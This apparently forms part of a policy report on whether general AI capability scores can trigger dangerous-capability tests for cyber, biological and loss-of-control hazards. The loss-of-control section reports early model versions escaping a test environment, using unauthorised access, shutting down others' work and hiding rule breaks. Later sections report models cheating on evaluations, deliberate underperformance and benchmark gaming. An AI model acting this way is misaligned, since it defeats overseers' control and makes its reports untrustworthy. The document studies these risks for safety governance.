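Claude Mythos Preview brought a jump in cyber capability in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. It was also about five months ahead of Anthropic's general capability trend on the AECI. Much of the cyber jump may therefore have been part of a general jump in capability, but the interval is too wide to tell how much was specific to cyber.

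For biology and chemistry, *FUSE* (2026) compares models' performance on 3,773 science questions with their performance on a subset of 138 that are closer to the knowledge needed for misuse. Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 percentage points lower on the subset, and Kimi K3, a much newer model, scored 14.8 points lower. These were among the largest gaps. Because the gap varies between models, models with the same general science score can differ in hazardous knowledge, which makes that score a less reliable trigger than it would be if the gap were constant.

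### Shared trends and narrow ranges

Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose release date accounts for 80% of the variance in both a general score and a hazard score, and the remaining 20% is independent between the two. The scores will correlate at 0.8 across all models, but among models released on the same day, the general score will not help predict the hazard score.

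Release date explained about half the variation in Zhu's leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu also cites a study by Kearns in which removing the effect of model scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. If a hazard benchmark followed release date as closely as Zhu's factor does, a correlation of 0.86 between the benchmark and the factor would fall to about 0.72 among models released at the same time, which is still strong.

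Such an adjustment also removes some real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods. If a general score predicts hazards no better than the date does, a company doesn't need it as a trigger and could simply test every few months.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that a general capability score predicted models' results on six ordinary benchmarks better than release date or training compute did. They used data from 38 models, fitting each relationship on older models and testing it on newer ones. The typical error was 14.6 percentage points with release date, 10.2 with training compute, and 6.8 with the general score, which was the first principal component of a model's results on the other benchmarks.

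Their forecast for a cyber benchmark was less accurate. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 66% on Cybench by January 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% in April 2026, well above the forecast even allowing for three more months of progress. They had warned that their method ignored gains from letting models reason for longer. They also had to forecast general capability and may have underestimated that instead, so the result doesn't show that cyber skill improved faster than general capability.

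Correlations also weaken when the models are closer in capability. Suppose general capability correlates with a hazard score at 0.9, so it explains 81% of the variation and other factors explain 19%. Among models with only a third of the spread in capability, its contribution falls to a ninth, from 0.81 to 0.09, while the other 0.19 stays the same. General capability then explains 0.09 ÷ 0.28 = 32% of the variation, and the correlation is √0.32 = 0.57.

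| Correlation across all models | With half the spread | With a third of the spread | Pairs in the narrowest group with the same order on both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 60% |

The last column assumes that both scores follow bell curves. Unrelated scores would give 50%. When a company argues that a new model is safe because it is slightly weaker overall than one already tested, it is comparing models within a narrow group. Even with a correlation of 0.9 across all models, the weaker of two similar models would have the higher hazard score about three times in ten.

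The early studies covered models with a very wide range of capability. Ren and colleagues included a half-billion-parameter model, which no company would test for weapons skills, alongside some of the best open models of 2024. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI warns similarly about its own comparisons, in which the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73.

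Small samples can also make these correlations unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines tests of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents. One measure correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 when the sample grew to 20. Ren and colleagues' 26 models provide better evidence, but the approximate 95% confidence interval for their biology correlation of 0.875 still runs from about 0.74 to 0.94.

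For a level trigger, the size of the prediction error matters more than the correlation. In the example, cutting the spread in general capability to a third sharply reduces the correlation but doesn't change how far a typical model's hazard score is from its predicted score. A company that wants to justify a trigger should therefore publish the prediction errors for recent frontier models, in percentage points or months of progress.

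### From a benchmark score to harm

Even if general capability measures perfectly predicted scores on a hazard benchmark, those scores might not predict harm. WMDP tests written knowledge, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that performance on written or simulated tasks may not carry over to a laboratory. Mythos Preview beat the experts' average on virology questions with images, but in the virus trial it did not help biologists enough to meet Anthropic's threshold.

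Each additional step between a general score and practical skill weakens the prediction. If a general score correlates with a benchmark at 0.87, the benchmark correlates with practical skill at an assumed 0.7, and the errors are independent, the general score correlates with practical skill at only about 0.61 (0.87 × 0.7). Estimating the real value of the second correlation would take trials with many models, and companies can't afford to run such trials on more than a few.

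A model that can behave harmfully will not necessarily do so. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose harmful tools when they act as agents. Safer behaviour correlated at only about 0.10 with general quality, as rated by users. The weak correlation matters little when someone deliberately uses a model to build a weapon, because that person supplies the intent, but it matters much more for loss of control, where the danger depends on what the model does without being asked.

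### How much error each job can tolerate

An error in percentage points can be converted into months of progress. Suppose a hazard benchmark has the same slope as WeirdML, 0.08, and a model scores around 50% on it. Each point on the general index then adds about 2 percentage points to the hazard score. The typical error in the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, 6.8 percentage points, would equal 3.4 index points, or about three months at the recent pace. That error comes from ordinary benchmarks, so the error for a hazard benchmark could be larger.

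A typical error of three months is small enough for a company to use a general capability score to schedule its dangerous-capability tests. The company could set its trigger six months before it expects the hazard, which allows for twice the typical error, and also test at fixed intervals in case the score misses something. If the typical error were a year, the company would have to set the trigger so early that testing on fixed dates would work about as well.

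With the same error, a screening threshold would have to be about seven points below the level at which the hazard is expected. If errors follow a bell curve, roughly one in 40 models at the hazardous level would still score below the threshold. Specialised models don't fit that curve because, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges, they may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

Replacing a hazard test with a general score requires a much smaller error, and the largest plausible error matters rather than the typical one. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were about four and a half points apart on the AECI, but their rates of full success on the Firefox test were 1.2% and 72%. If general capability alone explained this gap, each point would have to multiply the odds of success by about 3.3. On ARC-AGI, each point of the public index multiplies the odds of success by about 1.2.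 Either the Firefox test is unusually sensitive to general capability, or the two models differ in hacking skill by much more than their general scores suggest. In both cases, a company could not safely skip a cyber test just because a model's general score was a few points below the trigger.

When the hazard is rapid progress itself, the important error is in the measured rate of progress. The general factor matters here because, if developers began to improve a few skills much faster than the rest, the index could rise quickly without a broad gain in ability.

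## Cyber, biological and autonomy hazards set against the general trend

Hazard benchmarks are mostly written questions or short exercises. More realistic evidence comes from simulated corporate networks, from laboratories where novices try to follow a model's advice, and from the behaviour of models in use inside AI companies. Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula that helps to connect such evidence to harm:

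expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A general measure mainly concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI can also increase the number of attempts by making them cheaper. A developer can reduce that number by restricting who may use the model, but this does not change the model's capability score.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calculates a cyber version of the time horizon. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, isolated systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated how long experts would take on the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

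In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changes this estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI found that the horizon for METR's software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period, so cyber skill had been growing at nearly the same pace as software skill in general.

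Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. About eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at the institute's six tasks of eight hours or more. A government that had timed its preparations by the faster trend would have been more than a year late. AISI doesn't yet know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

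AISI also tests models on ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack needs many linked steps. On a range with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

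Steady progress can produce a sudden change like this. If the model has the same probability p of succeeding at each of the 32 steps, and a single failure ends the attempt, it completes the attack with probability p^32.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry a failed one. But the table shows how an attack can go from almost impossible to likely when the underlying skill improves by only a few percentage points.

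The public capability index would have given little warning of the jump. Mythos Preview was close to the industry's trend on that index, so a trigger based on the rate of progress would not have gone off. A trigger set at a fixed score could have worked, but only with a wide margin. Opus 4.6, which completed half of the range on average, scored 155.0. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of a model that could complete it, scored 161.7. Fewer than seven points therefore separated completing half of the attack from completing all of it, and the interval around GPT-5.5 Pro's score is almost six points wide.

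The 160-point trigger considered earlier would have first gone off on 5 March 2026. That is nine days after Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally, on 24 February, and about a month before it announced the model on 7 April. A trigger at 155 would have gone off by November 2025, at least three months before internal use began. But nobody had a good reason then to choose 155 over 160, because no model had come close to completing the range.

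A score also applies to only one version of a model. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the second range, but the newer one could. AISI concludes that a developer can change the frontier of cyber capability without releasing a new model. A trigger that applies once per release would miss such a change.

The direct tests have serious weaknesses of their own. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what models can do. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On the ranges, ten attempts per model are too few for a precise success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the results don't establish that Mythos Preview is better at the range than GPT-5.5. The model also starts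 with access to the simulated networks, which have no active defenders.

Mythos Preview scored far higher than other Claude models on the Firefox test, but the test is narrow. Anthropic ran it without some of the browser's main protections, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when those flaws were removed, but the original gap shows how reliably it exploited a few weaknesses, not what share of software it can break. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. In another outside test, it could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated environment.

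A completed range is therefore hard to interpret under a safety framework. OpenAI's High level in cyber refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but the ranges are not hardened. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm a model would cause. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026 and so has no cyber threshold. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of what the model had done in tests, and stated that its policy had not required the decision.

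Cybercrime estimates are still too uncertain to show how much harm AI adds. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even a 20% increase due to AI would be far smaller than the uncertainty in that baseline.

Over a year or more, cyber skill follows general capability closely, but a single model can be many months ahead of the trend. Only about two months separated Opus 4.6's partial attacks from Mythos Preview's complete one, so the warning time is short. A general score is a good reason to run cyber tests earlier, but it can't replace them. A company that tests only every six months could miss the entire change from partial to complete attacks.

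### Biological weapons

The largest public laboratory trial found a much weaker link between the knowledge a model contains and what people can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

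The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The estimate of AI's effect is imprecise because so few people succeeded. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

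Partial results favoured the AI group. With AI, 68.8% of participants kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

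Records of how participants used the models help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. So although the AI group submitted its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people needed to see how to do the work as much as they needed to know what to do.

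The effect is larger for written plans. AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* after testing more than 30 frontier systems. The report found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

#### A chain of required steps

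A biological attack fails if any one of its necessary steps fails. Anterola and colleagues express the chance of completing such a chain as a product:

P(success) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Each term is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. Making one step five times as likely makes the whole attack five times as likely only if the later terms stay the same.

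Suppose 1,000 novices each try to write a workable plan and then carry it out in a laboratory. Without AI, 200 write a workable plan and 10 of those can also do the laboratory work, so the chance of success is 20% × 5% = 1%. Now suppose AI gives all 1,000 a workable plan. If only the people who could have written the plan themselves have laboratory skill, 10 people still succeed. The chance of having a plan rises to 100%, but the chance of carrying it out falls to 1% because the average person who reaches the laboratory is less able. If laboratory skill is unrelated to planning ability, 50 people succeed, and the attack becomes five times as likely.

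A benchmark of biological knowledge gives the same result in both cases. The trial by Hong and colleagues looks more like the first, since the AI group was ahead at nearly every step but not at the end. But the trial can't rule out a milder form of the second, because its upper limit is a 2.6-fold increase.

A real attacker would also have to complete steps that the trial left out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) notes that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker must also get into a laboratory and obtain dangerous materials.

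The physical steps may not hold attackers back indefinitely. If models became good at spotting laboratory mistakes from photographs or descriptions, attackers' chance of completing the practical work could rise sharply while the models' scores on a written test changed little. Anthropic reports that most experts it surveyed consider hands-on skill important, but that some think it is less of a barrier than people claim.

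#### Uplift across model generations

Anthropic has repeated its virus-protocol trial with several models, always as a written exercise for PhD-level biologists. The results can be compared with the models' general capability over time.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures, out of 18 | Score relative to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32x |
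| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67 | 5.8 | 1.97x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 | not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | not stated | 4.3 | not stated |

The first three models improved in step with the general trend, but part of the gain came from a change in the trial rather than from the models. Participants had twice as many days in the Opus 4.5 trial as in the Opus 4 trial, and the internet-only group scored about 0.34, compared with 0.27 in the earlier trial (calculated by dividing the model-assisted group's score by the uplift).

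Opus 4.6 then did worse than Opus 4.5, although it was more capable overall, with a time horizon that METR estimated to be more than twice as long. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 scored higher on a test of unusual biological engineering, 0.60 against 0.52, and passed the lower thresholds on all six computational biology tasks, while Opus 4.5 had passed three. A company that relied on general capability, or even on those biology scores, would have expected Opus 4.6 to help people more with the protocol.

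Opus 4.6 may have been worse at this kind of help, or the difference may have come from the shorter deadline and the small groups of ten people. Anthropic acknowledges that the deadline may have distorted the result. The Opus 4.6 system card also lists a score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.5, slightly different from the figures Anthropic had published three months earlier.

The threshold also changed. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had committed in advance to treat either an uplift of more than 2x or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. The model's uplift fell just short of 2x. In February 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, which it considered more representative of what would happen in a laboratory. Mythos Preview, with 4.3 failures, would have met the old threshold. The new threshold is easier to defend,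 but a direct test whose threshold changes this much is no firmer a commitment than an index whose benchmarks change.

Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, and few researchers have measured how much AI helps with that, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, a small pilot with complete beginners, notes. Such studies need a lot of laboratory time and many participants. The trial by Hong and colleagues offered its participants almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time. Detecting a doubling in the completion rate with the usual reliability would take about 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

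General capability is therefore a loose guide to the quality of a model's written help and a very loose guide to whether someone could complete an attack. It gives early warning, but nobody can tell how early. Models were already outscoring experts on virology questions with images when the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from using them. A score that passed its trigger then would have been a fair reason to strengthen filters as a precaution, but not evidence that novices could make a weapon. Because the trial used models from mid-2025, it also doesn't show that novices would fail with a model from 2026.

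### Loss of control

When a model acts on its own, the harm depends on its capabilities (what it can do when it tries) and its tendencies (how often it does something without being asked to, or after being told not to). Harm also depends on what the model has access to and whether safeguards stop it.

Some of the relevant capabilities do rise with the general trend. Transformer reports that AISI found rapid gains in tests of self-replication, in which a model attempts the steps it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A model that can't do this is safer whatever its tendencies, but knowing that a model can copy itself is little help in predicting whether it will.

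Mythos Preview shows that a model can be more capable of causing harm even as it becomes less inclined to do so. Anthropic called it the "best-aligned" model it had released, meaning that its behaviour was closest to what the company intended, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared it to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because they go on harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for people to follow, and its users supervise it less because it usually succeeds.

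These effects can outweigh better behaviour. Suppose an older model conceals a rule violation in 10 of every million sessions, and a company trusts it with 2 million sessions a year. That gives 20 cases a year. If a newer model does so in only one session per million, but the company trusts it with 50 million sessions a year, there are 50 cases, and many of them involve more sensitive systems.

Early versions of Mythos Preview caused several incidents inside Anthropic in 2026. One version escaped a restricted test environment at a tester's request, but then published details of how it had done so without being asked. Others used access they had not been given, made internal material public, or shut down colleagues' work while carrying out a narrower request. In a few cases, a version broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic found clear concealment in fewer than one in a million of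 the coding sessions it monitored. It believes the models were using unacceptable means to complete the user's task and had no hidden goal.

These incidents are strong evidence that capable models sometimes exceed their instructions in real use, but weak evidence about how often. Anthropic learned of them through monitoring and staff reports, which would both miss a model that concealed its actions well. The incidents also show that access matters, since the version that left its test environment could not reach the model's own parameters because Anthropic kept them on separate, more heavily protected systems.

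A capability index would probably have given the early versions and the final one similar scores, so it could not have distinguished them. Anthropic made further changes in training, after which it saw no more incidents of the same severity, though the final model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The early versions took fewer unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, so comparing only how often the models took such actions would have been reassuring too.

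Signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable led Anthropic, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before using it widely inside the company. This is close to what a general capability trigger should do. The model passed the review, but Anthropic later wrote that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it deployed them. The incidents happened during long sessions on computers connected to a network, which Anthropic's automated behavioural tests had difficulty imitating, so the direct tests were too weak to find the problem even though the warning came in time.

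In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It separately reports that Opus 5 showed no new concerning tendencies. This second finding is necessary because equally capable models can behave very differently.

For loss of control, a general capability score indicates how much damage a model could do and how much access people are likely to give it, but not how it will behave. The score can give useful lead time if the developer acts on it before using the model internally, because some of the harm could occur during that use, months before any public release. Behavioural tests do not resemble real use closely enough to justify relaxing safeguards on a highly capable model. It is therefore safer to base access limits and monitoring levels on general capability,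 and to tighten them further if tests or incidents reveal a bad tendency.

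## How developers and models could distort the measures

The correlations between general scores and hazards were measured when a high general score triggered few safety obligations. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, quote the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. This original wording fits safety triggers more closely than the better-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". A trigger relies on the regularity that hazards rise with the general score, but it also gives companies a reason to interfere with the score.

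A developer may manipulate a score deliberately, for example by testing one model and selling another. It may also train its models to do well on popular benchmarks because customers look at them, without thinking about triggers. Or, when two methods are defensible, it may pick the one that suits it, perhaps without noticing. Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened, so a rule that punishes only bad faith would catch very few of these distortions.

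### Counting compute

Training compute is a count, so a developer can distort it only by leaving something out or misreporting an input. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips averaged 40% of their top speed. If the company reported 30%, the reported total would fall from 3.6 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Near a legal threshold, an error of that size could decide whether the law applies, but it matters much less for a testing schedule. With effective compute growing 30-fold a year, undercounting by a quarter delays a level trigger by ln(4/3) ÷ ln 30 = 0.085 years, or about a month. A schedule based on fourfold rises wouldn't change if the company undercounted every model by the same fraction.

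Effective compute leaves developers more room for honest choices, because a gain in efficiency can depend on the size of the training runs used to measure it. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The second figure is about four times the first, and Anthropic once required a full assessment when effective compute rose by a factor of four. A company that measured its new methods in small experiments, which are cheaper, could reasonably report the lower figure.

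### Choosing benchmarks and results

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

Picking the best result inflates a score even if the versions are identical. On a benchmark where chance gives each result a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about four points too high on average, and the best of three about 1.7 points too high. A company that wanted to stay below a trigger could instead report the lowest result.

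Several researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and say they began the study after the site seemed to show Cohere's model to users less often than rival models.

Llama 4 may also be a case of deliberate manipulation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied publishing results from an internal version of the model instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

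Ordinary optimisation can also inflate scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in their models' training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They regard such gains as adaptation to the site rather than an increase in general ability.

A model may even see the test questions during training, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, takes its tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it. OpenAI encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where pass rates on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight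 months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes how the company then had to check that benchmark for flawed tasks too. The pass rates alone can't show how much of the rise came from better coding.

An inflated score makes a level trigger go off early, which wastes money but isn't dangerous. Rate triggers are more vulnerable because inflating an older model's score hides acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview scored nine points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, a pace 3.3 times the baseline. If leaked questions had added three points to Opus 4.6's score and nothing to Mythos Preview's, the true gain would have been 12 points, or 4.4 times the baseline.

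The choice of benchmarks can also change how models compare. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it scored 61 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in the index the next day, dropping a science benchmark that models had saturated, and changed them again a few days later. Both models then scored 53, though neither model had changed.

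The second update replaced a banking test, and TNW reported that Astra had done worse than its predecessor in areas including banking support. Artificial Analysis gave good reasons for the changes, including saturation and the need for realistic tasks, and nothing suggests that it meant to help OpenAI. But a company that maintains its own index could have equally good reasons for changing it just as a model approached a trigger.

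A company could also lower the measured ratio by choosing a baseline that begins after progress sped up in 2024.

### Delaying a release

A company can lower its measured rate of progress without changing any scores, because the rate also depends on release dates. Mythos Preview gained its nine points in 61 days, which is 9 ÷ 61 × 365 = 54 points a year. If Anthropic had released it 60 days later, the rate would have been 9 ÷ 121 × 365 = 27 points a year. That would have reduced the rate from 3.3 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year to 1.7 times, which is less than double the baseline.

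In the version of the calculation that follows the three-month minimum, the same delay would have lengthened the time for Mythos Preview's 16-point gain over Opus 4.5 from 134 days to 194 and lowered the ratio from 2.7 to 1.8.

A company would find it hard to keep the measured rate down this way. If the next model also came out 60 days late, the gap between the two releases would return to 61 days and the measured rate to 54 points a year. To hold the rate at 27, the company would have to delay each model 60 days longer than the one before, and by the sixth it would be withholding a finished model for almost a year. It would lose customers, but it could still use the model for its own research, and such internal use is the main concern with the automation of AI research.

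### Choosing test settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A harness, the software around the model, supplies its tools and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". That is true with only one of the two harnesses described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

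ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the benchmark, ran the tests. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
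| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting in the Standard harness. All six adapter scores are above 96%, so the benchmark could hardly detect further improvement with the adapter, though it still has plenty of room to do so in the Standard harness.

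Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A level trigger should use the better result, because anyone with access to the model can use those features too. A rate trigger should use the same harness for both models it compares. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

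OpenAI had reasonable objections to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's model Sol after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Using those settings was an honest choice that also made the company look better, but a company whose model was close to a safety trigger could just as honestly choose the official harness and report the lower score.

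Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five of its figures within hours. OpenAI changed Astra's listed hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the run and the setup, and some of its changes favoured Anthropic's models.

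Another change raised Sol's score on a cyber benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell, so the company considered restoring the lower one. A safety trigger should use the higher score, even though the lower one is more useful to customers, because OpenAI's staff or someone who stole the model might be able to run it at that level. According to a note in the announcement, scores are "the maximum at any effort". This would be a good rule for triggers too, and it would stop a company from advertising one score and using a lower one in its safety framework.

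### Wording survey questions

Measurements of research uplift usually depend on questions that the company writes. Chan and colleagues suggest asking, "What percentage speed-up do you experience when using AI tools for this task?" If AI cuts a ten-hour task to two hours, one researcher might answer 80%, because the task takes 80% less time. Another might answer 400%, because she now works five times as fast. If the company took the 80% answer to mean 1.8 times as fast, it would record an uplift of 1.8x instead of 5x. That difference equals almost ten months of progress at the growth rate estimated earlier.

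Even clear survey questions can give misleading results, because people's standards change. Staff may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they expect more. They may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does all of it, so measured uplift could level off while automation advances. The wording around a question can also affect the answers, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's survey.

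### Distortion by the models themselves

Models can inflate their scores by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Comparing two models doesn't cancel out these errors, because some models cheat more than others. If a developer trained its next model to cheat less, the model's score could fall even though its ability had risen, and a trigger based on the rate of progress wouldn't register the improvement.

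A cyber trigger should count a successful break-in as evidence of ability, even if the model cheated instead of doing the task it was given. Breaking the rules of a hacking test may require the same skill the test is meant to measure, so it would be a mistake to score every cheating run as a failure. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in an incident centred on ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark.

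A model could also deliberately underperform, which would lower its scores and delay any trigger that depended on them.

### Comparison with direct tests

General scores are easier to inflate than scores on direct tests, and probably harder to lower without anyone noticing. Companies compete on general benchmarks and train for them. Few customers care how well a model answers questions about dangerous viruses, so a low score on a weapons test does not reduce a company's sales. The company also often designs, runs and grades that test itself.

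A broad index should also be harder to suppress than a single test. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI on the public index. If Sol's index score depended on that benchmark alone, switching off the two settings would lower it by 6.7 points, or nearly six months of progress. In an index of 20 equally informative benchmarks, the same change would lower it by about 0.3 points, or nine days. To get the full 6.7-point drop, the company would have to lower the results on all 20. If it lowered only a few results by a large amount, those results would stand out from the rest.

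This protection is weaker if one setting affects many benchmarks. If half of the 20 benchmarks used long tasks and the company switched off retained reasoning for all of them, the index could drop by more than three points, and the pattern would look like an ordinary weakness at long tasks. Customers also can't expose a false score for a model that the company uses only internally.

The other general measures don't have this protection. Changing the results on two or three long tasks could change a time horizon substantially. Surveys are the easiest to distort, because the company chooses both the questions and the people who answer them. Raw compute is the hardest to distort, because chips and training runs leave records that an outsider can compare with the reported total.

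### Remedies

Private test sets make it harder to train for a benchmark. Artificial Analysis gave them more weight in its index "to prevent gaming". With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on its semi-private ones. That gap could come from training for the public games, but the semi-private games may also be harder.

Test questions are hard to keep secret, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data from Chatbot Arena, because their models took part in so many comparisons. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a test, and it does not stop a company from using weak settings to lower its model's score.

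Outside testing handles the choice of settings better. ARC Prize published all 12 of Astra's results with their costs, so readers could see that the harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Those runs cost about $359,000 for one benchmark, and an index needs dozens. Many independent groups can't afford that, although a developer easily can. If developers pay, the tester should still choose the settings and decide what to publish.

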